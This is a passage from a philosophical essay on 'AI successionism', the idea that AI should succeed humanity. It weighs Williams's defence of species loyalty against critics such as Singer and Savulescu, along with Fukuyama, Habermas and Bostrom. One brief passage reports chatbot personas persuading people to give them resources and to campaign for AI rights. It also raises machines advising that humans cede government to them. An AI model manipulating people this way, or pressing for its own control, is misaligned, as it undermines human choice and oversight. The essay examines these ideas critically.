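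Nina Panickssery's comparison between humanity and one's family offers a reason to prefer human beings that does not require them to be superior. Critics may object that a racist could say the same thing about race, but wanting one's own group to continue is different from caring less about other people's suffering. The citizens of a small country might vote against merging with a richer neighbour because they want their own country to continue, without thinking that the neighbouring people's pain matters any less. They would be prejudiced if they refused to treat an injured person from that country in their hospitals.

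But Panickssery's defence has the awkward consequence that an engineer who feels closer to the machines he has built than to human beings ten thousand years from now could appeal to the same kind of reason. Sutton suggests that we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. The engineer's attachment would give him a reason to want the machines to do well, but it wouldn't give other people that reason or entitle him to decide for them.

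Sutton has a better case about how we treat machines. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that in some contexts people should regard them more as citizens than as tools. This view is hard to dispute if AIs turn out to be conscious and to have wishes of their own. But citizenship would entitle AIs to share a country with people, not to inherit it from them. Sharing would also be difficult in practice, because a machine might copy itself a million times before an election. If every copy had a vote, equal treatment could soon give machines control, so people who wanted to share power fairly would need new rules about copying.

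### Whether something has taken God's place

Some successionists use openly religious language. Samuel reports that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Shapiro, a former successionist, thinks Faggella sees humanity's replacement as something like a divine mandate. On Sean Illing's podcast, Samuel discussed how successionists borrow old ideas about salvation and transcendence.

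For example, at drinks after the symposium, a biologist told her that only a select group of people would make it through the merger with AI, which sounds rather like the religious idea that only an elect will be saved. A researcher from a large AI company said he didn't mind if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. This resembles the hope for life after death, though people have usually hoped to survive as individuals.

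Religious language alone doesn't prove much, since physicists use the term "God particle" without any religious meaning. It is more telling that some successionists give the universe a role that believers give to God. In Verdon's account, the universe favours a certain future and people ought to serve it. A guest on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, thinks that intelligence evolves not randomly but through constrained stages, from chemistry and biology to nervous systems and then digital minds. Someone could accept that as a scientific hypothesis without thinking we have a duty to bring about the next stage, but it begins to resemble providence when people treat the expected next stage as the right one.

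Other successionists are harder to describe as religious. In presenting an interview with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, The Trajectory says the coming minds would be "not divinely ordained" but made by other artificial minds. Sutton's argument for inevitability is about politics and engineering. Even his phrase about the point of view of the universe has a secular history, because Sidgwick used it for the standpoint from which everyone's good counts equally. Forethought relies on a prediction about who will make better decisions, Shiller relies on welfare, and neither argument depends on the universe having a purpose.

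Successionism does not follow from disbelief in God. A person who stops believing has no new reason to think that the universe is heading anywhere, and many people lose their faith partly because they see no purpose in nature. Verdon has to add a purpose, and he then faces a version of Plato's question about the gods: is greater intelligence good because the universe tends towards it, or for some other reason? If the universe tended towards stupidity, hardly anyone would think we ought to speed that up. But if intelligence is good for some other reason, the direction of the universe is irrelevant to whether we should promote it.

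### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit (2025) offers a psychological explanation of successionism. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. On his account, conflicting beliefs cause discomfort, so an idea that removes the conflict has a good chance of spreading, whether or not it is true.

In his view, people who build AI have several such conflicts. Most of them know the arguments that advanced AI could be disastrous but keep building it, and hardly anyone wants to be the villain. They may also be sad that machines will make their talents obsolete, or afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism can relieve all of this at once, because if machines are our rightful heirs, the builder is a hero on the right side of history and the future will be wonderful. Kulveit notes that other beliefs can also bring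 relief, such as the belief that it is better for the good guys to build AI first.

The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit gives no survey evidence for it. It is testable because, if it is right, successionism should be more common among people who build AI than among academics who know just as much about it but don't build it.

Even a successful test would not refute successionism, and Kulveit says that he is leaving aside whether it is true. A belief can spread because it is comforting and still be true, as when nervous passengers tell one another that planes rarely crash. One commenter complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and thought that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. People who believe they are saving the world can also see themselves as heroes. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the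 spread of ideas about AI doom, and had made notes on the subject.

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous. The best argument he gives against it, in an appendix, is that successionists often defend a modest claim, that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, and then act as though they had shown that the kind we are likely to get would be good. Sutton's call to embrace the next step with pride seems open to this objection, since he told Patel that succession could also turn out badly. Kulveit also thinks that human beings could become much wiser, individually and together, and should do so before deciding whether to hand over to anyone. Successionists would lose little by waiting if the future is as long as they hope.

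He is less convincing when he says that extinction would betray the generations who struggled to get us here. Many of them also struggled to pass on their religion, and most people don't think an atheist is obliged to keep it going for their sake. His claim that the main routes to succession are force and trickery also leaves out the gradual, voluntary route that Shiller proposes.

Kulveit's warning about trickery does pose a problem for Faggella, however. Kulveit says some chatbot personas have already persuaded people to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. He expects later systems to be much better at this. If millions of people one day gladly chose to have an AI run the future, their choice might show that the AI was wise, or only that it was persuasive.

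### Transformed humans and a new humanism

Torres objects to the term "AI successionism" because it leaves out people who want transformed humans, rather than newly built machines, to replace our species. Torres thinks most Silicon Valley enthusiasts of succession hold this view, and expects the two camps to disagree only about how humanity should end.

Torres's examples include the heads of two leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that we must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve and digitise his brain. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity overcome its physical limits, though he says this carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our biological species *should* die out, but argues that the species would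 die out once posthumans were in charge.

Torres is right that the label leaves something out. Sutton's prediction includes augmented humans, and Samuel met both kinds of enthusiast in New York. But a man who hopes to survive as a computer program may not want his neighbours to disappear. Torres thinks the man's plans would probably lead to that, but even if this is correct, failing to foresee their disappearance is different from wanting it.

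Torres groups these people under the label TESCREAL, which Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for a set of beliefs that includes transhumanism and the hope of settling space. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* calls these beliefs loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. A label this broad can make someone who wants better medicine look like an ally of someone who wants humanity to end.

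Alexander doubts that merging with machines would give us much of a future. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer playing alone. Then the computers improved, and the human no longer added anything. Alexander expects that by the time people can merge with AI, the merged beings will already lag behind AIs. But chess players only want to win, whereas someone might become a cyborg to live longer or hear new kinds of music, and would not care that a machine was ahead.

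Samuel thinks opponents of successionism need an answer to such people. She recalls a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one saying "I am but dust and ashes" and the other saying that the world was created for them. She believes successionists have forgotten the second slip. But she also rejects humanism that values only humans as they are now. She finds Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human" insufficient because humans have always changed. Even farming reshaped our jaws by changing our diet. She wants a new humanism that we can use to decide which changes to welcome and which to refuse.

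The history of our jaws makes it hard to say which version of humanity we should preserve. But nobody chose how our jaws changed, so their history does not show that we should change ourselves on purpose. Samuel starts from the idea that things are always valuable to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This gives us a reason, independent of God or the universe, to prefer human beings. It would not persuade the researcher who thought that the human spirit could live on in machines, because he already counts such machines, in some sense, as us.

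## Williams: siding with one's own species

Sigal Samuel's remark that "we're valuable to us" is close to the view of the British philosopher Bernard Williams, whose essay *The Human Prejudice* came out in 2006, after his death. Williams didn't think God or anything else had given human beings a special standing in the universe. He thought people could still reasonably favour human beings, because they are human themselves.

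### Failing a test and having no test

In the Renaissance, writers in the tradition of the poet Petrarch praised man as the most perfect of creatures, while Martin Luther thought that human beings were hideously fallen. Williams points out that both sides believed the human condition mattered to the universe, and that even the most wretched sinner was a central concern to God.

Williams thinks many modern unbelievers still hold this picture, though they believe they have given it up. In his view, when they call human beings tiny and unimportant, they are only rating us lower within it. His example is Bertrand Russell, who wrote mournfully about how short human life is and how vast and pitiless the universe is. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, by contrast, said the size of the universe impressed him much less than it did some of his friends.

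Williams thinks a person who stops believing in God should conclude that there was never a test of cosmic importance for human beings to fail, and so no failure to be disappointed about. Without a cosmic point of view, human activities can be important or unimportant only from some more ordinary point of view, and so far the human one is the only one available.

The same reasoning applies to our successors. If human beings have no special rank in the universe, neither do the beings that come after them. Williams would reject the claim that a world with more intelligence and culture is simply better. He would reply that insects, which have evolved into an astonishing variety of forms, are as wonderful as anything human beings have produced. People may value culture more than insects, but that is a human preference. A machine with a thousand times our understanding would rank above us only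 by the standards of creatures who value understanding.

This symmetry is a serious problem for successionists such as Sutton and Verdon, who appeal to the universe's point of view or direction. The University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, a page about one of Williams's lectures, quotes his complaint that philosophers who call our preference a prejudice are making "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". It is less of a problem for Shiller, who could say that misery is bad for whoever suffers it, whether or not the universe has a point of view. But the symmetry doesn't favour human beings either, because without a cosmic point of view neither side ranks above the other, so Williams needs a further reason for taking our side.

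### "It's a human being"

Williams favours human beings because they matter more to us. Some critics think anyone who favours humans must secretly believe that humans matter absolutely. Williams calls this a mistake, since people can put their own first without ranking them higher, as parents do with their children.

Other critics think the preference is a prejudice like racism unless Williams can say why humans should matter more to us. Williams replies that few racists have thought "he's black" was enough of a reason by itself. When they had to justify stopping black people from voting, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. These claims were false, and people believed them because they helped keep the system in place, but they at least seemed relevant to who should vote.

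The preference for humans seems to work differently. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like. Humans have literature and technology and pigs do not, but it is hard to see what literature has to do with being willing to eat a pig and not a person. So Williams thinks that "it's a human being" works as a reason without support from other facts about humans. He admits that this doesn't prove it is a good reason. A critic could say that the prejudice is so deep that we can't even invent excuses for it.

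Williams then asks the critics why the features on their own list should count if being human does not. Peter Singer, the best-known opponent of speciesism, thinks that killing a person is more serious than killing most animals because of features such as self-awareness and rationality. He thinks we should look for these features in each individual, as Rachels's moral individualism also requires. People do value these features, but they also value being human. Anyone who says the world is simply better for containing self-awareness and rationality has brought back the cosmic point of view.

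This directly challenges step 4. As with Olson's argument, whatever removes the special standing of human nature may also remove that of understanding and creativity.

### The impartial observer

Singer, a utilitarian, thinks self-awareness matters because it allows beings to suffer in special ways. Utilitarians often ask us to imagine an observer who knows everything and takes on all the suffering in the world equally. Our own sympathies fade with distance, and we can correct them by asking what this observer would want. Williams thinks the observer looks a lot like a reduced version of the Christian God.

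Other animals would cause much of the suffering the observer sees. If we took his concerns as our guide, we would have to consider stopping foxes from killing rabbits, and Williams finds something "altogether crazy" in the idea. But the philosopher Jeff McMahan, another critic of speciesism, has come close to endorsing it. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and quotes McMahan's "heretical conclusion" that we have reason to want all carnivorous species to become extinct.

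Williams also asks what it would be like to take on every creature's suffering at once, even for a few seconds. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on the experience would annihilate the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu reply that he has forgotten about happiness. They argue that an observer who also shared the world's pleasures would want to destroy the world only if its misery were greater. Grau answers that the pleasures would be little consolation to anyone who really felt all that pain. He compares the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would create a happy world if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says no.

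Grau may be right about how much a sane person could bear, but a utilitarian can count everyone's suffering without feeling it, just as an accountant can add up a town's debts without feeling each debtor's despair. The observer illustrates the claim that everyone's welfare counts equally, and that claim could be true even if nobody could bear to imagine all the suffering it covers. Williams gives us good reason not to model our lives on the observer, but Shiller's argument doesn't depend on the observer.

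Williams wants people to keep caring about animals. He notes that the dictionary definition of "humane" includes compassion for them. He thinks we have good reasons to extend our sympathies, and that these reasons come from within human life. Someone who agreed could also extend her sympathy to conscious machines without thinking she had to make way for them.

### The benevolent aliens

No other animal can argue with us about how we treat it, so Williams turns to science fiction to see what would happen if one could. He is more interested in aliens who mean well than in the ones who arrive to destroy us in some films, because we would just defend ourselves against an attack. If aliens wanted to eat us, he says, it would be crazy to debate their rights.

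In one version of Williams's thought experiment, the aliens are kind and want to live close to us, but they are unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms. A philosopher might say that their kindness matters morally and their looks do not. Williams asks what we should think if they aimed, without aggression, to make the world more disgusting.

In his main version, the aliens are benevolent, reasonable and moderately good-looking. They have much more experience than we do of running peaceful societies, and they have found that such societies break down if species assert themselves too much or cultures are too independent. So they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary.

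Williams expects that human beings would split into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would campaign under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". Williams compares them to Basque separatists, who fear that a more powerful neighbour will absorb their people. Their cause rests on loyalty to their own species. He thinks we already have this ethical idea and use it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We have never had to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

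The collaborators would appeal to principles that any reasonable being, including the aliens, could share. Williams points out that such principles, even if they exist, might not specify how two very different species should live together. The best solution might be a non-aggression treaty and a good deal of distance. But if the two species had to live together, and the aliens were right about what causes instability, he thinks the collaborators' principles would require us to give up our peculiarities.

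Williams then supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude, fairly and with regret, that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. The collaborators might agree. If they hesitated, they could not be sure that their hesitation was more than another selfish prejudice. He thinks the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

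People who resist the aliens have more arguments than Williams gives them. They could object that nobody may alter people's minds without their consent, let alone kill them, and that objection has nothing to do with species. To test species loyalty by itself, we can imagine that the aliens only offer a pill that removes the troublesome traits. People are free to refuse it, but after a few generations of free choices nobody has those traits. Someone who regretted this, and could not name anyone the aliens had wronged, would be relying on something like the loyalty that Williams describes.

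### When we have built the newcomers

Artificial successors could take the aliens' place in this story, equally patient and with the same evidence that people govern themselves badly. But unlike the aliens, who arrive whether we want them or not, artificial successors will exist only if people build them. People would have to ask which side they are on only after choosing to create another side, and they could choose not to create one.

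Once the machines existed, though, we might owe them more than we would owe the aliens, because we would have made them. A child may crowd a house as much as a lodger would, but the parents are responsible for the child's existence. If the machines were conscious, their makers could hardly justify treating them as invaders.

The machines would also be less foreign. They would probably have learned from human writing, and might know our songs and jokes better than we do. This would make them easier to live with and give the collaborators more arguments. It might also confuse the resisters, who would find some of what they wanted to defend in the machines too.

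On the other hand, we would have more reason to doubt the machines' advice than the aliens', because the aliens formed their opinion of us independently. If a machine concluded that people should leave the government to machines, its opinion might reflect how a company with a stake in the outcome had trained it.

Finally, machines might be loyal to their own kind, and humans who resisted them couldn't accuse them of anything humans don't do themselves. But engineers shape what machines care about, and might build machines that lacked this loyalty or sided with us.

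### Loyalty, racism and arbitrariness

Singer answers Williams's last question by saying that he would be on the side that does what is right. He admits that the idea of a fair and well-informed judge deciding to remove our species is far-fetched. But if removing us were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should reject the tribal instinct and accept the verdict.

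Savulescu argues that species loyalty is no better than racism. He says that racists could have stopped at "he's white", just as Williams stops at "she's human". He adds that people who favour humans could have offered bad excuses, such as the claim that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and never claimed that they had to work that way.

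That is a fair reading of Williams, but Savulescu is right about what matters for the justification. A racist who stopped making excuses would be no less racist. Williams also mentions another difference: other human beings can speak for themselves. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, whereas with animals that is the only question. This is a good reason to distinguish our attitude to pigs from racism, but it doesn't distinguish a preference for humans over artificial successors from racism, because those successors could also speak for themselves.

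Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, in at least six places by Grau's count. Savulescu says that being human is a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom, and that neither matters morally in itself. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us probably wouldn't mind much, so it seems we don't really care about species.

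Grau answers that the idea of a human being is much older than genetics. It is the everyday idea of the kind of creature we are, and he thinks it would include our silicon neighbours. Patrone (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'*, and Grau reports that she too denies that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind. This reply makes loyalty to humanity less arbitrary, but also less exclusive. If silicon people who had grown up and worked among us would count as human, some artificial beings might one day count too. Williams's resisters would then have to decide whom they were defending, a question that also arises for cyborgs.

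The dispute is partly about how much weight to give our ordinary practices. Savulescu says that we show what we really value when we disconnect the feeding tubes of people who will never regain consciousness. Grau replies that we don't eat our dead, an example he takes from the American philosopher Cora Diamond. A corpse has no rationality to respect and can't suffer, so we seem to be responding to the fact that it was a human being. McMahan grants that moral individualists find such practices hard to justify, but he asks whether this counts against the theory or the practices.

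Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that critics such as Singer and McMahan have misunderstood Williams's essay, which she connects with his wider doubts about moral theories. If she is right, it is a mistake to ask Williams for a principle that ranks humans, aliens and machines, because he doubted that ethics needed such principles. But people will still disagree about whether to build successors, and those who want to build them may fairly ask for more than an appeal to how we have always lived.

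### How strong the loyalty could be

Savulescu later helped develop a more cautious version of Williams's idea. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, return to the burning building. In one case, a permanently unconscious human being is in one room and a kind, intelligent extraterrestrial is in another, with time to save only one. They think we ought to save the extraterrestrial. This suggests that Williams's example depended on our assuming that the people in the fire could think and feel.

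In another case, the human being is as conscious and intelligent as the extraterrestrial. They find it plausible that a rescuer may choose the human, and suggest that the reason is a shared history. Only other humans share the part of our biological and cultural past in which we developed the abilities that set us apart from other animals. This helps explain why loyalty might extend to the whole species and no further, although most of its members never meet.

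They think the reason is weak, however, and may apply only after we have met our duties to persons of every kind. McMahan doubts that species membership matters at all, but says that even if it did, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans than for others. A man who lets two strangers drown to save his brother may have an excuse, but Pugh and colleagues point out that he would have none if he saved one stranger instead of two because the one was white. They concede that partiality for humanity might turn out to be a prejudice similar to racism, unless someone can defend it better than they can.

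A weak reason to do something can be enough if there is no stronger reason against it. A slight reason to take the scenic road home is enough if nobody is waiting for me. Machines that nobody has built have no claims for us to neglect. So unless Shiller is right that we ought to create the happiest successors we can, a modest loyalty to humanity could be enough reason not to replace ourselves, though not enough to justify mistreating machines once they existed.

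### Value in a universe without God

Williams's symmetry point depends on his claim that nothing has objective value. The philosopher Guy Kahane rejects Williams's case for that claim in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013). He argues that naturalism, rather than disbelief in God, threatens objective value, so a non-believer can still hold that pain, for instance, is bad in itself.

Kahane also thinks Williams gives up objective value too calmly. If to be valuable just *is* to be objectively valuable, and nothing has objective value, then nothing is valuable at all, however much we care about it. Williams needs to show that mattering to us is a way of really mattering, and he mostly takes this for granted.

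On Kahane's account, the cosmic point of view is the widest one, which takes in everything of value everywhere. How significant something is from there depends on its value and on how much else of value there is. A person's suffering can be less significant in a hospital crowded with other sufferers, but not because the person is alone in a vast hall. If ours is the only planet with life, we may be the most important thing in the universe. God would make us *less* important, since any value we had would be tiny beside that of a perfect being.

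This gives non-believers a reason to care whether intelligent life survives, but a poor reason to want it to be human. Kahane says it isn't especially important that we are the beings who give the universe its value, and that others might have been much better. On his account, conscious machines could keep value in the universe as well as we could. They would also reduce our relative importance. If humans had all the value in the universe today, and machines later created nine times as much, our share would fall to a tenth.

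So a non-believer who accepts objective value can't rely on the symmetry point. She has to consider whether successors would have better lives, as Shiller claims. But she can keep her loyalty to humanity, which also gives her a reason to favor it. Grau adds that if some reasons hold whatever we want, some of them might be reasons for humans to care about humanity.

Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, thinks that both Williams and Kahane have misunderstood why people feel insignificant. Writers who express the feeling, such as Pascal, dwell on how small and brief we are, and Hughes knows of none who mentions the number of other civilisations. He suggests that our lack of power troubles them. A mass of warm air can be causally significant because it turns a storm into a hurricane, even if the hurricane harms nobody. We have almost no significance of this kind for the universe as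 a whole, and Hughes thinks we would feel pleased with ourselves if we could steer galaxies.

A few literary quotations are weak evidence about why people in general feel small. But Hughes usefully points out that power is valuable only for what we can do with it. Machines that spread across the stars would affect the universe far more than we do, though that would not make their civilisation better than one that stayed at home and looked after its members well.

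### Experiments with imaginary robots

Williams's essay contains a claim about psychology, that we treat "it's a human being" as a reason without relying on other differences. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, ran six experiments that bear on it. They showed people photographs of human beings, and told some of them that the person in the picture was an advanced robot. In several of the experiments, participants rated the supposed human or robot from 0 to 10:

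| Participants in the experiment | What they rated | Described as human | Described as a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 | Comfort interacting | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 301 | Comfort shopping at its pharmacy | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| 201 | Its service in a health shop | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| 610 | Its service in a shop | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The first, second and last experiments also had a third group. In the last, some participants rated the employee believing it was human, then learned it was a robot and rated it again. Their second ratings averaged 5.5, so first believing it was human didn't make them any kinder to it.

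Participants also thought that the robots lacked something, so these results may not show simple favouritism towards humans. In the health-shop experiment, the researchers described the robot as indistinguishable from humans "in every way", but participants gave it an average rating of 1.7 for consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning, compared with 7.0 for the human. Once the researchers took account of these ratings, and of how far participants saw the robot as a living organism, the label "robot" no longer predicted how people rated the service.

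This counts somewhat against Williams. If knowing that the robot wasn't human were enough for people, they would have no need to deny it a mind. In another experiment, 200 people watched a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Those who heard that robots could were more comfortable with the idea of a robot in a shop (5.1 compared with 3.9). So people seem to care whether a robot has a mind as well as whether it is human.

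This doesn't show that the participants were prejudiced, because a robot could look and talk exactly as we do and feel nothing. Many experts on consciousness would also doubt that such a robot had feelings. The last experiment is more troubling. The researchers told all 519 participants that a robot was physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, and told some of them that such robots worked in radioactive mines until the radiation destroyed them. On a scale from 0 to 100, those participants rated the robot's ability to understand harm at 40, compared with 47 in a group told nothing about how the robots died. Their moral concern for the robot was 35, compared with 51. A third group was told that the robots wore out with age, and its ratings were close to those of the group told nothing about death.

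Working in a mine is no evidence that a robot understands less. De Freitas and colleagues think that people deny robots a mind to feel better about using them. Denying robots a mind for this reason closely resembles the racist excuses Williams described, and it suggests that loyalty to humans may not stay as innocent as he hoped if machines become useful enough to exploit. But the experiments were about shop assistants and miners, and someone might be happy to buy aspirin from a robot without wanting robots to replace humanity.

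### Someone who feels no loyalty

Two days before the experiment with 610 participants, the researchers asked them how far they agreed with statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". About 35% scored low, and they rated the robot's service about as highly as the human's. Some people may feel no loyalty to humanity at all, like the AI researcher who told Samuel that he didn't mind if no humans survived.

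Williams's own theory of reasons makes it hard for him to criticise such a person. In slightly simplified form, it says:

*A has a reason to do X only if sound reasoning could lead A from what A already cares about to doing X.*

Savulescu objects that if this were true, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to, and people with the wrong desires would be permitted to do anything. He thinks we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whether or not we want to.

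Grau replies that Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of feeling among a person's motivations, as well as present desires, and thought that imagination could change them. The researcher might say that he doesn't mind if humanity ends, and then picture a world in which nobody will ever again teach a child to swim. If he found that he did mind, he would have had a reason to care about humanity all along.

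The researcher might also picture it clearly and still not mind. Williams could then point out that devotion to intelligence has no more support from the universe than devotion to human beings, but he couldn't say the researcher was ignoring a reason, only that they were on different sides. The rest of us would still have our own reasons to resist.

A believer could tell the researcher that God values human beings even if the researcher does not. On Williams's theory, that would give the researcher a reason only if he cared about what God values, or could come to care. If Savulescu is right that some reasons hold for people whatever they care about, the believer could appeal to such a reason, but so could an atheist who thinks that human life is good.

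## Fukuyama, Habermas and Bostrom: human nature as a limit without God

On Williams's account, loyalty to humanity gives a reason only to people who feel it or could come to feel it. Some thinkers look to human nature for a limit that would hold for everyone, without appealing to God. If they succeed, step 1 is false, because human nature has a special standing that doesn't come from God.

### Fukuyama's Factor X

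The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, famous for arguing that liberal democracy had outlasted its rivals, thinks communism failed because it rested on a false picture of human nature. Marx expected people to care about humanity as a whole, but they care mainly about relatives and friends. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) feared that biotechnology might change human nature, which labour camps had failed to do.

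This worries Fukuyama because he thinks human rights depend on human nature. According to Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, he sets aside God as an alternative source of rights because people rarely reach political agreement about religion, and law and custom because custom cannot support universal rights. He argues that human beings can be equal in dignity only if they all share something, which he calls Factor X. It consists of reason, language, moral choice, emotion and any other such abilities "coming together in a human whole", which human genes make possible, and no single ability is enough by itself.

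His main argument against genetic enhancement goes roughly like this:

1. People have equal rights because they are much alike by nature.
2. If some parents buy better genes for their children, people will become much less alike.
3. So genetic enhancement threatens equal rights.

Thomas Jefferson wrote that nature had not made some people with saddles on their backs and others booted and spurred to ride them. Fukuyama borrows this image and fears that engineers could make people of both kinds.

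But equal rights would be fragile if they depended on people being alike. If scientists found that left-handed people reasoned much better than everyone else, left-handers would not gain a right to rule. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, points out that people already differ widely in strength, health and talent, yet institutions still protect them. For example, the tallest 90% of the population don't gang up on the rest, although they could.

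Fukuyama's argument is more convincing as a prediction about how people will behave. He told Walker in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History* that medieval aristocrats grew taller than the poor because they ate better, and that this visible difference reinforced the belief that aristocrats deserved more power. Genetic differences could reinforce a similar belief without justifying it.

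Walker suggested that upgrading everyone at once would be less bad, since everyone would still be equal. Fukuyama replied that one of the greatest dangers was unexpected consequences. Our emotions evolved over hundreds of thousands of years, he argued, and nobody knows what would happen if we adjusted them. In These Times' *All Too Human*, a hostile review of his book, uses this point against him, arguing that if the genome is so complex and fragile, engineers will not get far in redesigning people. That is a fair reply to the fear that they will succeed, but failed attempts could still do a lot of harm.

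Neither worry gives much reason to object to the last human generation dying childless and leaving the Earth to machines, since nobody would dominate anybody else and nobody would have tampered with human emotions. Fukuyama's argument counts more against a world in which people live beside superior beings than against one with no people left.

Factor X is also hard to apply to beings that have only part of it. When Walker asked about Neanderthals, Fukuyama said they posed "a real problem". He would want to protect them from pain and from losing their children, but if they never developed past the age of seven, he might not let them vote. He thinks his dog has the emotions of a three- or four-year-old. So different parts of Factor X seem to support different rights.

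Machines could have some of these parts too. In 2002 Fukuyama expected them to come close to human intelligence but thought them very unlikely to acquire emotions. He considers emotions at least as important as reason, because our purposes and values come from them. Even if a machine acted angry, he sees no way to tell whether it felt angry. But if a machine did have every human feeling and ability, it would lack only human genes. Denying it dignity for that reason would be like denying dignity to the Martian who matches us in every capacity.

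### Deriving an "ought" from an "is"

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume observed that writers often move from saying how things are to saying how they ought to be, without explaining the change. Human beings naturally grieve, for example, but it doesn't follow that they ought to. Critics say that anyone who derives rights from human nature makes this mistake.

Fukuyama's reply, which follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, is that wants, needs, happiness and health connect facts to reasons:

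*This man is dehydrated. He needs water to live, and he wants to live. So he has reason to drink.*

This reply works fairly well for people as they are, but the technologies that worry Fukuyama could change what people want. Suppose a drug removed all interest in friendship. The fact that human beings need friends would no longer give those who had taken it a reason to seek them. So the reply supplies standards for beings who have human nature, but no reason to keep that nature. People today may want their descendants to have friends, which gives them a reason to refuse the drug, but that reason depends on what they happen to want, as it does for Williams.

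Another objection is that much of human nature is bad. Bostrom lists murder, rape, torture and racism among the things our nature makes us prone to. Fukuyama answers that philosophers have to discuss which human ends matter most. That is sensible, but they cannot choose among the parts of human nature just by appealing to what is natural, because the bad parts are natural too. In an essay on transhumanism, Fukuyama adds that our good traits are closely connected to our bad ones. He is probably right about some of them. A father who could never feel anger, for example, might not defend his children. But other bad parts of our nature, such as dementia, do not seem to support any good trait.

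Enthusiasts for enhancement face the same problem. Rubin (2009), in *Human Dignity and the Future of Man*, notes that a sceptic could accuse them of concluding that we should take charge of our nature because we can. People have always overcome natural limits, but that doesn't show that they ought to keep doing so, just as the fact that they have always grieved doesn't show that they ought to keep grieving.

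### Habermas and the designed child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also wants secular reasons that people with different outlooks could accept. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, a chapter of his book *The Future of Human Nature*, he worries about parents choosing their children's genes. His argument is roughly this:

1. Moral life depends on people seeing themselves as the authors of their own lives, and one another as equals.
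2. They have been able to do so partly because nobody decided what anyone would be like by nature.
3. A woman whose parents designed her would know that someone had made that decision.
4. She might then find it harder to see her life as her own, or herself as her designers' equal.
5. So we should be very cautious about designing people.

All parents shape their children. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano can argue with them and give it up when she leaves home, but she cannot give up her genes. According to *An Empirically Informed Critique of Habermas’ Argument from Human Nature*, Habermas thinks that parents who design a child, for instance by choosing her genes because they want a concert pianist, also commit her to a particular life project.

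Habermas says only that we cannot rule out these effects, and he doesn't claim to have a conclusive moral argument. He leaves open whether parents might use gene editing to prevent serious inherited disease.

Bostrom replies that a woman with chosen genes has just as much choice about her life as if chance had picked them, and more if they make her healthier. He recalls that in the 1970s people wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation. He also argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women turned out to make their children musical, nobody would want to ban it on the grounds that a violinist might one day learn that her parents had "programmed" her.

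The comparison with in vitro fertilisation is weak because the procedure alone does not let parents choose a child's traits. The Mozart example is better because the parents in it do set out to give their child a talent. It suggests that parents can intend to improve a child without making her less free. It would be more worrying if they could also decide what she wanted to do with the talent.

People who build artificial successors might do that. Companies already try to control what their AI systems value and refuse to do. If such a system were a person, it would have more reason than any gene-edited child to wonder whether its opinions were its own. So Habermas's argument gives a reason not to build such beings, partly for their own sake.

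But this is a reason to prefer beings that arose by chance to beings that were designed, whether or not they are human. It would not count against aliens who had evolved, and it might count less against machines whose engineers had not chosen their traits. If the machines outlived their designers, they could perhaps treat one another as equals, as siblings can even when their parents were tyrants.

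Habermas's argument also fits awkwardly with his other work. He usually separates morality, which concerns what is equally good for everyone, from ethics, which concerns what is good for a particular person or group. *Ruptured formalism*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, argues that he must now overturn this distinction. He tries to protect morality by appealing to an ethics of the species, meaning the way human beings understand themselves. But a shared way of life can give its members rules without giving them a duty to continue it, just as the rules of chess govern how the pieces move without obliging anyone to keep playing chess.

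### Kant and rational machines

Immanuel Kant distinguished dignity from price by saying that something with dignity has no equivalent that could replace it. He thought that dignity belongs to beings who can govern themselves by moral principles. He believed those principles hold for every rational being, and he speculated about rational beings on other planets.

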